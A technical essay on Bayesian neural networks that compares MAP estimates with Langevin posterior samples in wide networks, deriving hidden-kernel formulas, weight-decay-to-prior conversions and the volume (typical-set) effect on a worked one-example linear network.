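# MAP estimates and Langevin samples of the weights of wide Bayesian neural networks

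## The weight posterior of a wide network and two ways to summarise it

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. The distribution begins as a prior, which gives the plausibility of each weight setting before any data arrive. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior once there are training examples. Even a modest network has thousands of weights, so anyone who uses the posterior has to summarise it. One common summary is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the weight setting with the highest posterior density. Another is a collection of weight settings drawn at random from the posterior, for instance by Langevin sampling, which adds Gaussian noise to gradient steps. In wide networks, which have many units in each hidden layer, these two summaries can give quite different impressions of the same posterior.

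### Prior, likelihood, posterior and predictions

Write θ for the full list of weights, and X and Y for the n training inputs and their targets. The prior is a density p(θ). The likelihood p(Y | X, θ) is the density of the observed targets on the supposition that θ is the right weight setting. In regression the usual supposition is that each target equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The log likelihood is then a constant minus the sum of squared errors over 2σ². Bayes' rule combines the two:

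p(θ | X, Y) = p(Y | X, θ) p(θ) / p(Y | X)

The denominator, called the evidence, is the integral of the numerator over all weight settings. Nobody can compute it for a large network, but it does not depend on θ. It therefore cancels when an optimiser compares two weight settings, and it does not appear in the gradient of the log posterior, which a Langevin sampler follows.

To predict the target y\* of a new input x\*, a Bayesian averages over the posterior:

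p(y\* | x\*, X, Y) = ∫ p(y\* | x\*, θ) p(θ | X, Y) dθ

This is the predictive average, which Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) call the "Bayesian model average" in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*. If two weight settings fit the training data equally well but disagree about x\*, both contribute to the average, and their disagreement widens the predicted distribution. The mean of that distribution can serve as the prediction and its variance as a measure of confidence.

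An integral adds up density times volume, so a region with enormous density contributes almost nothing if it is tiny enough. MacKay objected to MAP estimates in *Hyperparameters* because they maximise the density and ignore the volume.

### Why the MAP estimate is ordinary training with a penalty

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) presents the MAP estimate as a way to avoid integrating over the weights. If the posterior is very concentrated around its highest point, the prediction averaged over all weights is close to the prediction at that point, and an optimiser can search for the point.

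What the optimiser has to minimise follows from taking logarithms. The log posterior is the log likelihood plus the log prior, minus the log evidence, which does not depend on θ. Give every weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance s². The log prior is then a constant minus Σ θ_j² / 2s². Flip the signs, multiply through by 2σ², and the MAP estimate is the weight setting that minimises

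Σ (y_i − f(x_i; θ))² + (σ²/s²) Σ θ_j²

The first sum is the usual squared-error loss. The second is a penalty on squared weights, known as weight decay. Its coefficient is the noise variance divided by the prior variance, so noisier targets or a tighter prior mean a heavier penalty. Training a regression network to convergence with weight decay therefore finds a MAP estimate, or at least a local peak of the posterior, for some prior and noise level. Much of Bayesian deep learning starts from this fact. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) note in *Position* that a common family of approximations treats an optimised network as the MAP estimate and builds a local approximation around it.

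In a wide network, the prior can still influence the MAP estimate when there is a lot of data. The squared-error loss grows with the number of examples and the penalty does not, so one might expect the prior's influence to vanish given enough data. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* describes this expectation but adds that, in wide networks, a continuum of weight settings maximises the likelihood. These settings fit the data equally well, so the penalty determines which of them the MAP estimate favours.

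### The width-scaled prior

The prior variance of the output weights should shrink as the network gets wider. In a network with one hidden layer of N units, the output is a sum of N terms, each a hidden activation times an output weight. If the prior variance of the output weights stays the same while N grows, the variance of the sum grows in proportion to N, and a very wide network predicts huge outputs before it is fitted to any data. Neal (2012), in *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining*, prevents this by dividing the prior standard deviation of the output weights by the square root of the number of hidden units. In his illustrations, it falls from 4 with one hidden unit to 0.4 with a hundred.

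Under the width-scaled prior, the weights in every layer are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance equal to one over the number of inputs to that layer. This keeps activations roughly the same size from layer to layer at any width.

When s² is one over a layer's number of inputs, the penalty coefficient on that layer's squared weights is σ² times the number of inputs. Using a single weight-decay coefficient for the whole network corresponds to a prior with equal variance in all layers. Unless all layers have the same number of inputs, this is a different prior, with a different posterior and MAP estimate.

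Some authors, including Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, write the same model with a weight variance that does not depend on width and a factor of one over the square root of the width in the network's formula. This only rescales each weight, so the distribution over functions and the function at the MAP estimate stay the same.

### Kernels as a way to compare weight settings

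Comparing two weight settings number by number makes little sense, because different settings can compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes θ but not the function. In a linear layer, the same is true of any rotation of the hidden units, provided the next layer's weights are rotated to match. A useful comparison needs a quantity that is invariant to these transformations, such as the hidden kernel.

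Collect the activations of layer ℓ in a matrix A_ℓ with one row for each training example and one column for each of the layer's N units. The hidden kernel is the n by n matrix

K_ℓ = (1/N) A_ℓ A_ℓᵀ

Its entry for examples i and j is the product of their activations, averaged over the units. On the diagonal this is an example's mean squared activation, and off the diagonal it measures how similarly the layer represents two examples. (In a nonlinear network one has to say whether the activations come from before or after the nonlinearity. In a linear network there is no difference.)

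The input kernel K_0 is the same matrix computed from the raw inputs, XXᵀ divided by the number of input dimensions. For a network with L hidden layers and D outputs, the output kernel K_{L+1} is YYᵀ/D, where Y contains the training targets. In a classification task with one-hot targets, its entry is 1/D for a pair of inputs from the same class and 0 for a pair from different classes. Two photographs of cats with very different pixels may therefore have a small entry in the input kernel, but their entry in the output kernel is 1/D. If a network learns a representation of its task, its hidden kernels move away from the input kernel and towards the output kernel.

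Kernels also matter for prediction. Aitchison (2020), in *Why bigger is not always better*, holds the hidden activations of a network fixed and averages over the output weights under the width-scaled prior. Each output's vector of n training targets is then Gaussian with mean zero and covariance K_L + σ²I, where K_L is the kernel of the last hidden layer and I is the identity matrix. The layers below the output weights therefore affect the targets only through K_L, so a summary of the posterior that gets K_L wrong also gets the covariance used for prediction wrong.

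Readers of the recent physics literature may find "kernel" used in two senses. Baglioni and colleagues distinguish the kernels of actual activations, which are the ones defined here, from the "renormalised" kernels that appear in formulas for a network's outputs after one integrates over the weights. The two kinds coincide only in the limit of infinite width.

### The infinite-width limit

Under the width-scaled prior, a network's output is a sum of many small random contributions, so by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as the width goes to infinity. The outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian, with covariances given by a kernel. A distribution over functions with this property is a Gaussian process, and this one is called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). Neal derived it in the 1990s for one hidden layer, and *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*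 (2017) and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extended it to deep networks.

For linear layers the limit fits on one line. Each output's vector y of training targets has the distribution

y ~ N(0, K_0 + σ²I)

This is the earlier covariance with K_L replaced by the input kernel. As Aitchison points out, it is also exactly the distribution from Bayesian linear regression on the raw inputs, as if the hidden layers were not there. With a nonlinearity, the kernel is a more interesting function of the inputs, but the architecture and the prior still determine it, and it does not depend on the targets. As a result, feature learning disappears and inference reduces to regression with a predetermined kernel (*Beyond NNGP*, 2026).

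Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) extended those results from the prior to the posterior in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*. They proved that the posterior over functions converges to the posterior of the Gaussian process, provided the likelihood depends on the weights only through the network's outputs and keeps the same form at every width. They checked this by rejection sampling, a slow but exact method in which they drew weights from the prior and kept each draw with probability proportional to its likelihood. For networks with three hidden layers and widths from 1 to 1,000, they made two million draws per width and kept between 3,187 and 8,596. The means and covariances of the predictions approached those of the NNGP as the width grew.

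Hron and colleagues are much more cautious about the weights themselves. In the infinite-width limit, the posterior of almost any single weight returns to its prior, because the network has so many interchangeable units that fitting the data requires little change in any one of them. They stress that little can be inferred from this about a finite network. Many tiny shifts can add up to a good fit, and comparing each weight with its prior would miss this. The limit also holds the number of examples fixed while the width grows, whereas realistic networks, as Baglioni and colleagues note, are typically not wide compared with their data sets. The NNGP is best used as a reference point for finite networks.

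### What a sampler returns

An optimiser returns one weight setting, with no indication of how much probability lies near it or what the rest of the posterior looks like. A sampler returns a finite set of weight settings, θ_1 to θ_S, and the predictive average becomes the mean of S predictions. The same set gives the spread of those predictions, and the average and spread of any other quantity computed from the weights, including hidden kernels. Each draw is also a single weight setting, and it lands in any given region with probability equal to that region's share of the posterior. All this assumes that the sampler draws from the posterior, but Langevin sampling does so only in the long run and in the limit of small steps, and the popular minibatch version, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), adds further error. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026)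 describes samplers of this general kind as more faithful to the posterior than variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to it, but as computationally demanding and sensitive to their settings. Sommer and Rügamer, who advocate sampling, think its reputation for heavy computation is out of date. They say that sampling from a good starting point now takes about as long as the optimisation that found it, where older methods took ten or a hundred times longer, though current uses typically involve only millions of parameters.

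### The question, and a network small enough to work by hand

A single weight setting can misrepresent the posterior, and it is not obvious whether width makes this better or worse. Width makes the posterior over functions simpler, since in the infinite-width limit it is a Gaussian process with a known kernel, and a simpler distribution ought to be easier to summarise. But width also adds weights, and *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2018) warns that in high dimension a single point, even the MAP estimate, is typically a poor summary of a posterior.

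Aitchison made the contrast calculable by expressing it in terms of kernels. For deep linear networks, he found that the hidden kernels of the MAP estimate move from the input kernel towards the output kernel at every width. Under Langevin sampling, the hidden kernels behave similarly when the width equals the number of outputs, but they return to the input kernel as the width grows far beyond that number, so on this analysis the two summaries differ more in wider networks.

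The smallest network that can show the effect has one training example, with input x = 1 and target y = 2. It has N linear hidden units and one output. Hidden unit i has the activation w_i, since the input is 1, and the output is

f = Σ v_i w_i

The hidden layer has one input, so the width-scaled prior on each w_i is N(0, 1). The output has N inputs, so the prior on each v_i is N(0, 1/N). Each product v_i w_i then has prior variance 1/N, and the N products together give f a prior variance of 1 at any width. The target is therefore two prior standard deviations from zero, which is a little surprising but not extreme.

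With a single example every kernel is a single number. The input kernel is K_0 = 1 and the output kernel is K_2 = 4. Between them is the hidden kernel,

K_1 = (1/N) Σ w_i²

The log posterior over the 2N weights, up to a constant, is

−(2 − Σ v_i w_i)² / 2σ² − ½ Σ w_i² − (N/2) Σ v_i²

The first term rewards a good fit to the target. The other two are penalties from the prior, and the one on the output weights is N times as strong.

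## Computing the MAP estimate and its kernels

The hidden kernels of a deep linear network's MAP estimate have a closed form. Aitchison found it by rewriting the log posterior in terms of kernels and setting the derivatives to zero. The short derivation shows where the width enters.

### From a density over weights to a function of kernels

Let N_ℓ be the number of units in layer ℓ, with N_0 for the number of input dimensions and N_{L+1} = D. Layer ℓ computes A_ℓ = A_{ℓ−1} W_ℓ, and the width-scaled prior gives each entry of W_ℓ the variance 1/N_{ℓ−1}. For a given A_{ℓ−1}, each column of A_ℓ is therefore Gaussian with mean zero and covariance K_{ℓ−1}. Aitchison writes such columns as a matrix times standard Gaussian noise, a step known as whitening:

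A_ℓ = Uᵀ V_ℓ, where UᵀU = K_{ℓ−1}

The matrix V_ℓ has one row per example and one column per unit, and its entries are independent with variance 1. Its log density is minus half the sum of its squared entries. Substituting for V_ℓ turns this into a function of two neighbouring kernels:

log p(V_ℓ) = −½ Tr(V_ℓ V_ℓᵀ) + const = −(N_ℓ/2) Tr(K_ℓ K_{ℓ−1}⁻¹) + const

The trace equals n when a layer has the same kernel as the layer below, and it grows when the layer enlarges the activations. If there is no noise, the outputs must equal the targets, so the output layer contributes a term of the same form with the output kernel K_{L+1}. The log density to maximise is then

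−½ Σ_{ℓ=1}^{L+1} N_ℓ Tr(K_ℓ K_{ℓ−1}⁻¹) + const

The data determine K_0 and K_{L+1}, which leaves the L hidden kernels to solve for. Each one appears in two terms of the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to K_ℓ to zero gives

N_{ℓ+1} K_ℓ⁻¹ K_{ℓ+1} K_ℓ⁻¹ = N_ℓ K_{ℓ−1}⁻¹

and multiplying from the left by K_ℓ gives

N_{ℓ+1} K_{ℓ+1} K_ℓ⁻¹ = N_ℓ K_ℓ K_{ℓ−1}⁻¹

So the matrix S = N_ℓ K_ℓ K_{ℓ−1}⁻¹ is the same in every layer. With a single training example, this is because the terms of the sum are positive numbers whose product does not depend on the hidden kernels, and positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are all equal.

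To find S, multiply the L + 1 copies of it together. The hidden kernels cancel, and S^{L+1} = (N_1 ⋯ N_{L+1}) K_{L+1} K_0⁻¹. Taking the root and climbing ℓ layers from the input gives the MAP kernel:

K_ℓ = c_ℓ (K_{L+1} K_0⁻¹)^{ℓ/(L+1)} K_0

c_ℓ = (N_1 ⋯ N_{L+1})^{ℓ/(L+1)} / (N_1 ⋯ N_ℓ)

If all hidden layers have the same width N, the factor simplifies to c_ℓ = (D/N)^{ℓ/(L+1)}.

The product K_{L+1} K_0⁻¹ is not symmetric, so it is better to avoid it in numerical work. The expression K_0^{1/2} (K_0^{−1/2} K_{L+1} K_0^{−1/2})^{ℓ/(L+1)} K_0^{1/2} gives the same matrix without c_ℓ and requires only eigendecompositions of symmetric matrices.

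### Why the whitened mode is also the mode over the weights

The mode over the V_ℓ is also the mode over the original weights. This needs an argument because V_ℓ depends on the lower layers' weights through U, and a change of variables can move the mode of a density by stretching some regions more than others. *Feature Learning in L₂-regularized DNNs* (Jacot, Hongler and colleagues, 2022) uses an argument for networks with weight decay that also shows why the two modes coincide here.

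Split each weight matrix into two parts:

W_ℓ = A_{ℓ−1}⁺ A_ℓ + R_ℓ

The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, and A_{ℓ−1} R_ℓ = 0. The residual R_ℓ has no effect on any activation in the training set. It is orthogonal to the other part, so the squared norms of the two parts add up, and any residual other than zero lowers the prior density for nothing in return. At the mode it is zero. What remains is the smallest weight matrix that turns A_{ℓ−1} into A_ℓ, and its log prior is

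−(N_{ℓ−1}/2) ‖A_{ℓ−1}⁺ A_ℓ‖² = −(N_ℓ/2) Tr(K_ℓ K_{ℓ−1}⁻¹)

This is the whitened expression again, so both densities have their maximum at the same kernels.

For the output layer, Aitchison writes the last term as the log likelihood of the targets with covariance K_L, but leaves out the log-determinant of K_L that such a Gaussian density contains. The result is therefore the mode over all the weights, which is what a MAP estimate normally means. Including the log-determinant would average over the output weights and maximise over only the hidden ones. The difference is small in the one-example network. At width 10, K_1 is 0.632 without the log-determinant and 0.584 with it, and the gap closes as the network widens.

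### Shape and scale

Apart from the factor c_ℓ, the MAP kernel moves from the input kernel to the output kernel in equal multiplicative steps. Suppose there are three hidden layers, and the input and output kernels share an eigenvector with eigenvalues 1 and 16 respectively. Without c_ℓ, the eigenvalues along that direction are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 from input to output. They do not depend on the width, so the hidden kernels have the same shape whether each layer has a hundred units or a million.

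With D = 10 and N = 1000, the scale factors for the three hidden layers are 0.316, 0.1 and 0.032, and the sequence becomes 1, 0.63, 0.4, 0.25, 16. The activations shrink through the hidden layers, and the output weights make up the whole difference. Under the width-scaled prior, the mean of every hidden kernel is K_0 at any width, but the MAP estimate does not preserve this scale. In the log density, each layer's trace is multiplied by that layer's width, so large activations in a wide hidden layer reduce it far more than large outputs from a layer of ten units. The volume term would offset this reduction, but the density of a single weight setting leaves it out.

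Aitchison calls the change of scale "potentially pathological" and attributes it to MAP inference itself. For unequal widths he writes c_ℓ as the geometric mean of the later widths over that of the earlier ones, to the power ℓ(L+1−ℓ)/(L+1). Widening the later layers therefore enlarges K_ℓ, and widening layers 1 to ℓ shrinks it. (The sentence in Aitchison's appendix that puts this into words has the direction reversed. The formula is right.)

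### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that there is no noise, every kernel is invertible, and the layers have enough units. Some of these assumptions can be relaxed.

Aitchison leaves out noise to get an exact solution, and expects noise to weaken the link between K_L and the output kernel only marginally. The formula still holds with noise if one computes the output kernel from the network's fitted outputs instead of the targets, so the size of the effect depends on how close the fitted outputs are to the targets. In wide networks the fitted outputs can shrink a great deal, and according to *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) they go to zero at infinite width under a penalty equivalent to the width-scaled prior.

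The kernels can be invertible only if there are at least n input dimensions and n units in every hidden layer. The output kernel usually has no inverse, since its rank is at most D. With 500 photographs in ten classes, it is a 500 by 500 matrix of rank at most ten. The symmetric version of the formula still works because it inverts only K_0. The hidden kernels then also have rank at most ten, so ten hidden units per layer are enough, where the derivation above needed 500. This agrees with *Error Bound Analysis for the Regularized Loss of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025), whose closed form for the stationary points requires only that each hidden layer be at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output.

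The assumption of linearity is harder to drop. For ReLU networks, in which each unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, Jacot and colleagues obtain a penalty of the same form, but with the pseudo-inverse of the kernel taken after the nonlinearity. Each layer's kernel must still lie between those of its two neighbouring layers, but no general formula gives its position. They trained a small ReLU network with weight decay on images of the digits 7, 8 and 9. The hidden representations clustered by digit, which means their kernels moved towards the output kernel, as the linear formula would suggest.

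### The one-example network

For the network with input 1 and target y = 2, the formula has L = 1, D = 1, K_0 = 1 and K_2 = y². It gives

K_1 = |y| / √N

This is easy to check by hand. Without noise, the weights must satisfy Σ v_i w_i = y. For a given K_1, the sum Σ w_i² equals N K_1, and the smallest output weights that reach the target are proportional to the w_i, with Σ v_i² = y²/(N K_1). The two penalties in the log posterior then add up to

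N K_1 / 2 + y² / (2 K_1)

Increasing K_1 raises the first term and lowers the second. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at K_1 = |y|/√N. This value of K_1 is 0.632 at N = 10 and 0.063 at N = 1000, while the prior mean of K_1 is 1 at both widths.

The calculation determines the kernel but not the individual weights. At N = 10, one MAP estimate has w_i = 0.795 and v_i = 0.251 in every unit. Another has w_1 = 2.51 and v_1 = 0.795 in the first unit and zero weights in the other nine. Both give an output of 2 and have the same posterior density, since they differ only by a rotation of the hidden units.

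### One weight-decay coefficient gives a different MAP estimate

Ordinary weight decay uses one coefficient c for every layer, where the width-scaled prior has σ² N_{ℓ−1} for layer ℓ.

Jacot and colleagues solved the linear case with one coefficient. The hidden activations again interpolate between input and output in equal multiplicative steps, so the kernels have the same shape as before. Their scale differs, however. With one coefficient, the unnormalised products A_ℓ A_ℓᵀ do not depend on the width at all once the layers are wide enough. The hidden kernel is this product divided by N, so it falls as 1/N in every hidden layer, whereas under the width-scaled prior it falls as 1/N^{ℓ/(L+1)}. In the one-example network, one coefficient gives K_1 = |y|/N:

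| Penalty | K_1 at N = 10 | K_1 at N = 1000 | Σ w_i² at N = 1000 | Σ v_i² at N = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width-scaled prior | 0.632 | 0.063 | 63.2 | 0.063 |
| One coefficient | 0.200 | 0.002 | 2 | 2 |

At N = 1000, the kernel of a network trained with plain weight decay will differ from the formula for the width-scaled prior by a factor of 32.

The functions that the two penalties select are more closely related than the kernels. In a linear network, multiplying the weights of one layer by a constant and dividing those of another by the same constant leaves the output unchanged. ReLU networks allow this too, even unit by unit. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, point out that such a rescaling preserves the function but changes the squared norm of the weights. As a result, in a linear or ReLU network without biases, the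 MAP function under layer coefficients λ_1, …, λ_{L+1} is the same as under a single coefficient equal to their geometric mean. For linear networks, a theorem of Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025) in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* also shows this. The singular values of each layer's weights scale as one over the square root of that layer's coefficient, while those of the fitted map depend only on the product of the coefficients.

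For the width-scaled prior, the equivalent single coefficient is

c = σ² (N_0 N_1 ⋯ N_L)^{1/(L+1)}

In the one-example network this is σ²√N, so c has to grow with the width for plain weight decay to keep finding the same function. Many people instead tune c once and keep it fixed as they widen the network. In the linear case, the smallest squared norm a network needs to represent a given map depends on the map's singular values and the depth, but not on the width once the network is wide enough (Jacot, 2022, *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*). With c fixed, the penalty on a given function therefore stays the same as the network widens, whereas under the width-scaled prior it grows, in proportion to √N in the one-example network.

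A small hidden kernel is informative only relative to the kernel that the prior for the same layer would give, because rescaling changes both. With c = σ²√N, both layers of the one-example network have prior variance 1/√N. The prior over functions is the same as under the width-scaled prior, but the prior mean of K_1 is 1/√N instead of 1. The MAP value is 2/N, so the ratio of MAP value to prior mean is 2/√N, the same as under the width-scaled prior.

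### Converting a weight-decay setting into a prior

The coefficient σ²/s², which links weight decay to the prior variance s², holds for squared error summed over the examples. For summed cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) gives 1/(2s²). Most training code averages the loss over examples instead of summing it, which brings in a factor of n:

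| Loss, with penalty c Σ θ_j² | Prior variance s² |
|---|---|
| Squared error, summed over examples | σ²/c |
| Squared error, averaged over examples | σ²/(nc) |
| Cross-entropy, summed over examples | 1/(2c) |
| Cross-entropy, averaged over examples | 1/(2nc) |

Many optimisers take a decay setting w and add wθ to the gradient, in which case c = w/2. For squared error, the prior variance also depends on the noise variance σ², which ordinary training doesn't specify. The same training run is therefore a MAP estimate for many pairs of noise and prior variance, and one has to choose σ² to determine the prior.

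A classifier trained on 50,000 examples with averaged cross-entropy and w = 0.0005 has c = 0.00025 and s² = 0.04 in every layer. In a layer with 512 inputs, the width-scaled prior has variance 1/512, or about 0.002, so the prior implied by this setting has about twenty times the variance. Matching the width-scaled prior requires w = N_{ℓ−1}/n in each layer, which is about 0.01 for the layer with 512 inputs.

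To train with the width-scaled penalty, one can either set the coefficients layer by layer or use one coefficient throughout and put the square-root factor in the network's formula, as Baglioni and colleagues do. The second form is known as the NTK parameterisation. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) shows that the two penalties are equal. It also reports that weight decay improved finite networks by up to 6% more in the NTK parameterisation than in the standard form with one coefficient, and that layerwise coefficients gave standard networks this benefit too. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025) shows that gradient descent takes the same path in both forms only if the learning rates also differ by layer.

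Papers describe and scale the prior differently, so comparing them requires some care. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin, Ober and colleagues, 2021) calls isotropic Gaussian priors the de facto standard for Bayesian neural networks, but that phrase alone does not specify whether the variance changes from layer to layer. *Laplace Redux* (2021) states that its default is one variance for all weights. In *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) use unit-variance weights with the square-root factor, so a single coefficient acts as the width-scaled prior in their hidden layers, but they divide the output by an additional factor that grows with the width.

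None of these conversions applies to AdamW, which shrinks the weights in a separate step instead of adding a penalty to the loss. In *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied language models whose normalisation layers make the output insensitive to the scale of the weights. Under AdamW, the typical size of a weight in such models settles at a level proportional to the square root of the ratio of the learning rate to the decay coefficient. A posterior has no learning rate, so this coefficient cannot be a prior precision. Fan and colleagues recommend increasing the coefficient in proportion to the square root of the width, with no decay for embeddings and normalisation gains. They also discuss an earlier rule that increases it in proportion to the width. This rule resembles the width-scaled penalty, but its purpose is to keep the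 product of the learning rate and the coefficient constant, since the recommended learning rate falls as one over the width.

### Finding the mode and checking it

For a nonlinear network there is no formula, so one has to minimise the loss plus the layer penalties numerically. With one hidden layer and linear units this is safe, because every stationary point is either a global minimum or a saddle that gradient descent almost always escapes. Chen and colleagues show that with two or more hidden layers there can be local minima that are not global. *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (2022) attributes these minima to the weight decay, since deep linear networks have none without it. With weight decay, the point where all weights are zero is always a local minimum in these networks. Close to zero the output is a product of at least three small factors, so moving away improves the fit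 by less than it adds to the penalty. It therefore makes sense to start from several initialisations of ordinary size and keep the result with the lowest objective.

There is also a cheap test of whether the optimiser has arrived. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) shows that neighbouring linear layers balance at any stationary point of a loss with one coefficient. With layer coefficients λ_ℓ the condition becomes

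λ_ℓ W_ℓᵀ W_ℓ = λ_{ℓ+1} W_{ℓ+1} W_{ℓ+1}ᵀ

Taking traces shows that λ_ℓ ‖W_ℓ‖² must be the same in every layer. In the one-example network at N = 1000, the width-scaled penalty has coefficients in the ratio 1 to 1000, and the squared norms are 63.2 and 0.0632, so the two products are equal. If the products differ, either the network has not converged or its coefficients are not the stated ones. Saddles, poor local minima and the all-zero point also satisfy this condition, so it is still necessary to compare solutions from several starts.

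## Testing whether the mode represents the probability around it

The balance condition can help confirm that an optimiser has reached the MAP estimate, the mode of the posterior over the weights, but it does not measure how much probability lies nearby. In a wide network, there is usually almost no probability near the mode because the region around it has too little volume.

### A Gaussian in many dimensions

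A standard Gaussian in d dimensions has independent coordinates with mean zero and variance one. Its density at distance r from the origin is proportional to e^(−r²/2), so the origin is the mode. The probability of landing between r and r + dr is this density times the volume of a thin shell, which *A Conceptual Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods* (2019) gives as proportional to r^(d−1) dr. Up to a constant, the log probability per unit of radius is

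(d − 1) log r − r²/2

For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the probability density of the distance r from the mode is largest at r = √(d − 1). The Gaussian density falls as r increases, while the volume of a thin shell at radius r grows, and in high dimension these effects balance close to √d.

For a standard Gaussian in one dimension, 68% of draws land within a distance of 1 from the mode. In ten dimensions, about one draw in 5,800 does. In a thousand dimensions, 90% of draws lie between 30.5 and 32.8 from the mode, although the density at the mode is about e^500 times the density at a typical draw. MacKay gives this shell a thickness of 2.8, but a shell that thick holds about 95% of draws. *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2017) calls the region that holds nearly all the probability the typical set.

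The same geometry applies to any Gaussian over network weights. *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) points out that for a layer with D weights, each with standard deviation s, typical draws lie about s√D from the mean. The draws are also far from one another.

The mode can be far from typical samples and still summarize them well, depending on which quantity one wants to know. For a Gaussian, the average of any linear function of the coordinates equals its value at the mode. But the squared length of a standard Gaussian vector in d dimensions averages d and is zero at the mode. MacKay makes a related point that two densities over a long weight vector can differ enormously in value and still agree on the few low-dimensional quantities of interest. The mode is a poor summary of hidden kernels because their diagonal entries are averages of squares.

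### The volume term

The posterior probability of a hidden kernel depends on the volume of weight settings that produce it. In the one-example network, the settings with a given K_1 satisfy Σ w_i² = N K_1, so they lie on a sphere of radius √(N K_1) in N dimensions. The shell formula, rewritten in terms of K_1, gives a volume proportional to K_1^(N/2 − 1) dK_1. The logarithm of the factor K_1^(N/2 − 1) is (N/2) log K_1 − log K_1, and only the first term grows with N.

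With n examples, the determinant |K| replaces K_1. A scaling argument shows why the power is again N/2. Multiplying all the activations in a layer by t multiplies the volume of any region of them by t^(nN), because they form an n by N matrix. It also multiplies the kernel by t² and its determinant by t^(2n), so |K|^(N/2) also grows by a factor of t^(nN). The exact volume per unit of kernel space is proportional to |K|^((N−n−1)/2), which differs from |K|^(N/2) by a factor that does not depend on N.

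The volume term is therefore (N/2) log|K|. The penalty from the width-scaled prior is (N/2) Tr(K J⁻¹), where J is the kernel of the layer below. Both have the same factor of N/2. One might expect the volume term to be a small correction that fades in wide networks, but it stays as large as the penalty at every width. Taken together they give

(N/2) [ log|K| − Tr(K J⁻¹) ]

If the objective contains only the trace, the best kernel is zero. Adding the volume term makes the best kernel K = J, so the layer passes on the kernel it received. Aitchison derives the same volume term by finding an objective whose gradient matches the average drift of Langevin sampling, where the added noise makes the samples depend on volume.

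In the one-example network at N = 1000, moving K_1 from 1 to its MAP value of 0.063 raises the log prior density of the hidden weights by 468 but lowers the volume term by 1,380.

### The exact posterior of the one-example network

For this network the posterior of K_1 has a closed form if there is no noise. The prior density of K_1 is the volume factor times the Gaussian density of the weights, K_1^(N/2 − 1) e^(−N K_1/2). Averaging over the output weights makes the target Gaussian with mean zero and variance K_1, which contributes K_1^(−1/2) e^(−y²/(2K_1)). The product is

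p(K_1 | y) ∝ K_1^((N−3)/2) exp( −½ (N K_1 + y²/K_1) )

This is a generalised inverse Gaussian distribution, with density proportional to x^(p−1) e^(−(ax + b/x)/2), where a = N, b = y² and p = (N − 1)/2.

Textbooks give the mean as a ratio of Bessel functions, which overflow ordinary double precision at N = 1000. For even N a recurrence is easier. Write M_p for the mean of the distribution with index p, start from M_(−1/2) = |y|/√N, and apply

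M_p = (2p + y²/M_(p−1)) / N

for p = 1/2, 3/2 and so on up to (N − 1)/2. One more step gives the variance, M_p (M_(p+1) − M_p).

At N = 1000 and y = 2, the posterior mean of K_1 is 1.003 and its standard deviation is 0.045. The MAP value of 0.063 is 21 standard deviations below the mean. The posterior density of K_1 at that value is about e^937 times lower than at its peak.

The density over the weights gives the opposite ranking. At a typical posterior draw, each of the 2,000 weights lowers the log density by about half a unit, for a total of 1,003. At the MAP estimate the total is 63. The MAP estimate therefore has about e^940 times the density of a typical draw, but weight settings like it occupy so little volume that a sampler would never draw one.

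At N = 10 the disagreement is much smaller. The posterior of K_1 has mean 1.26 and standard deviation 0.45, so the MAP value of 0.632 is 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, and about 4% of the posterior lies below the MAP value. But the MAP estimate still moves K_1 down from its prior mean of 1, which is the wrong direction. A target of 2 is larger than expected under the prior, so the data raise the posterior mean above 1.

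### The mode depends on the coordinates

The mode over the whitened variables coincides with the mode over the weights, but a change of variables generally moves the mode, even though it leaves every probability unchanged.

In the one-example network there are several reasonable sets of coordinates, each with its own mode:

| Summary of K_1 | N = 10 | N = 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mode over all the weights (MAP estimate) | 0.632 | 0.0632 |
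| Mode over the hidden features, output weights integrated out | 0.584 | 0.0627 |
| Mode over K_1 itself | 1.073 | 1.001 |
| Mode over log K_1 | 1.226 | 1.003 |
| Posterior mean | 1.260 | 1.003 |

All five rows describe the same posterior. Integrating out the output weights hardly helps, because the density still omits the volume of the N remaining hidden weights. Using K_1 as the coordinate includes the whole volume term, which moves the mode from 0.063 to 1.001 at N = 1000.

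MacKay (1998), in *Choice of Basis for Laplace Approximation*, pointed out that when a model's parameters are probabilities, replacing them with the unconstrained inputs of a softmax changes the mode and any approximation fitted around it. The softmax version can be the better one. Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, show that a suitable change of parameters can make any weight setting the mode.

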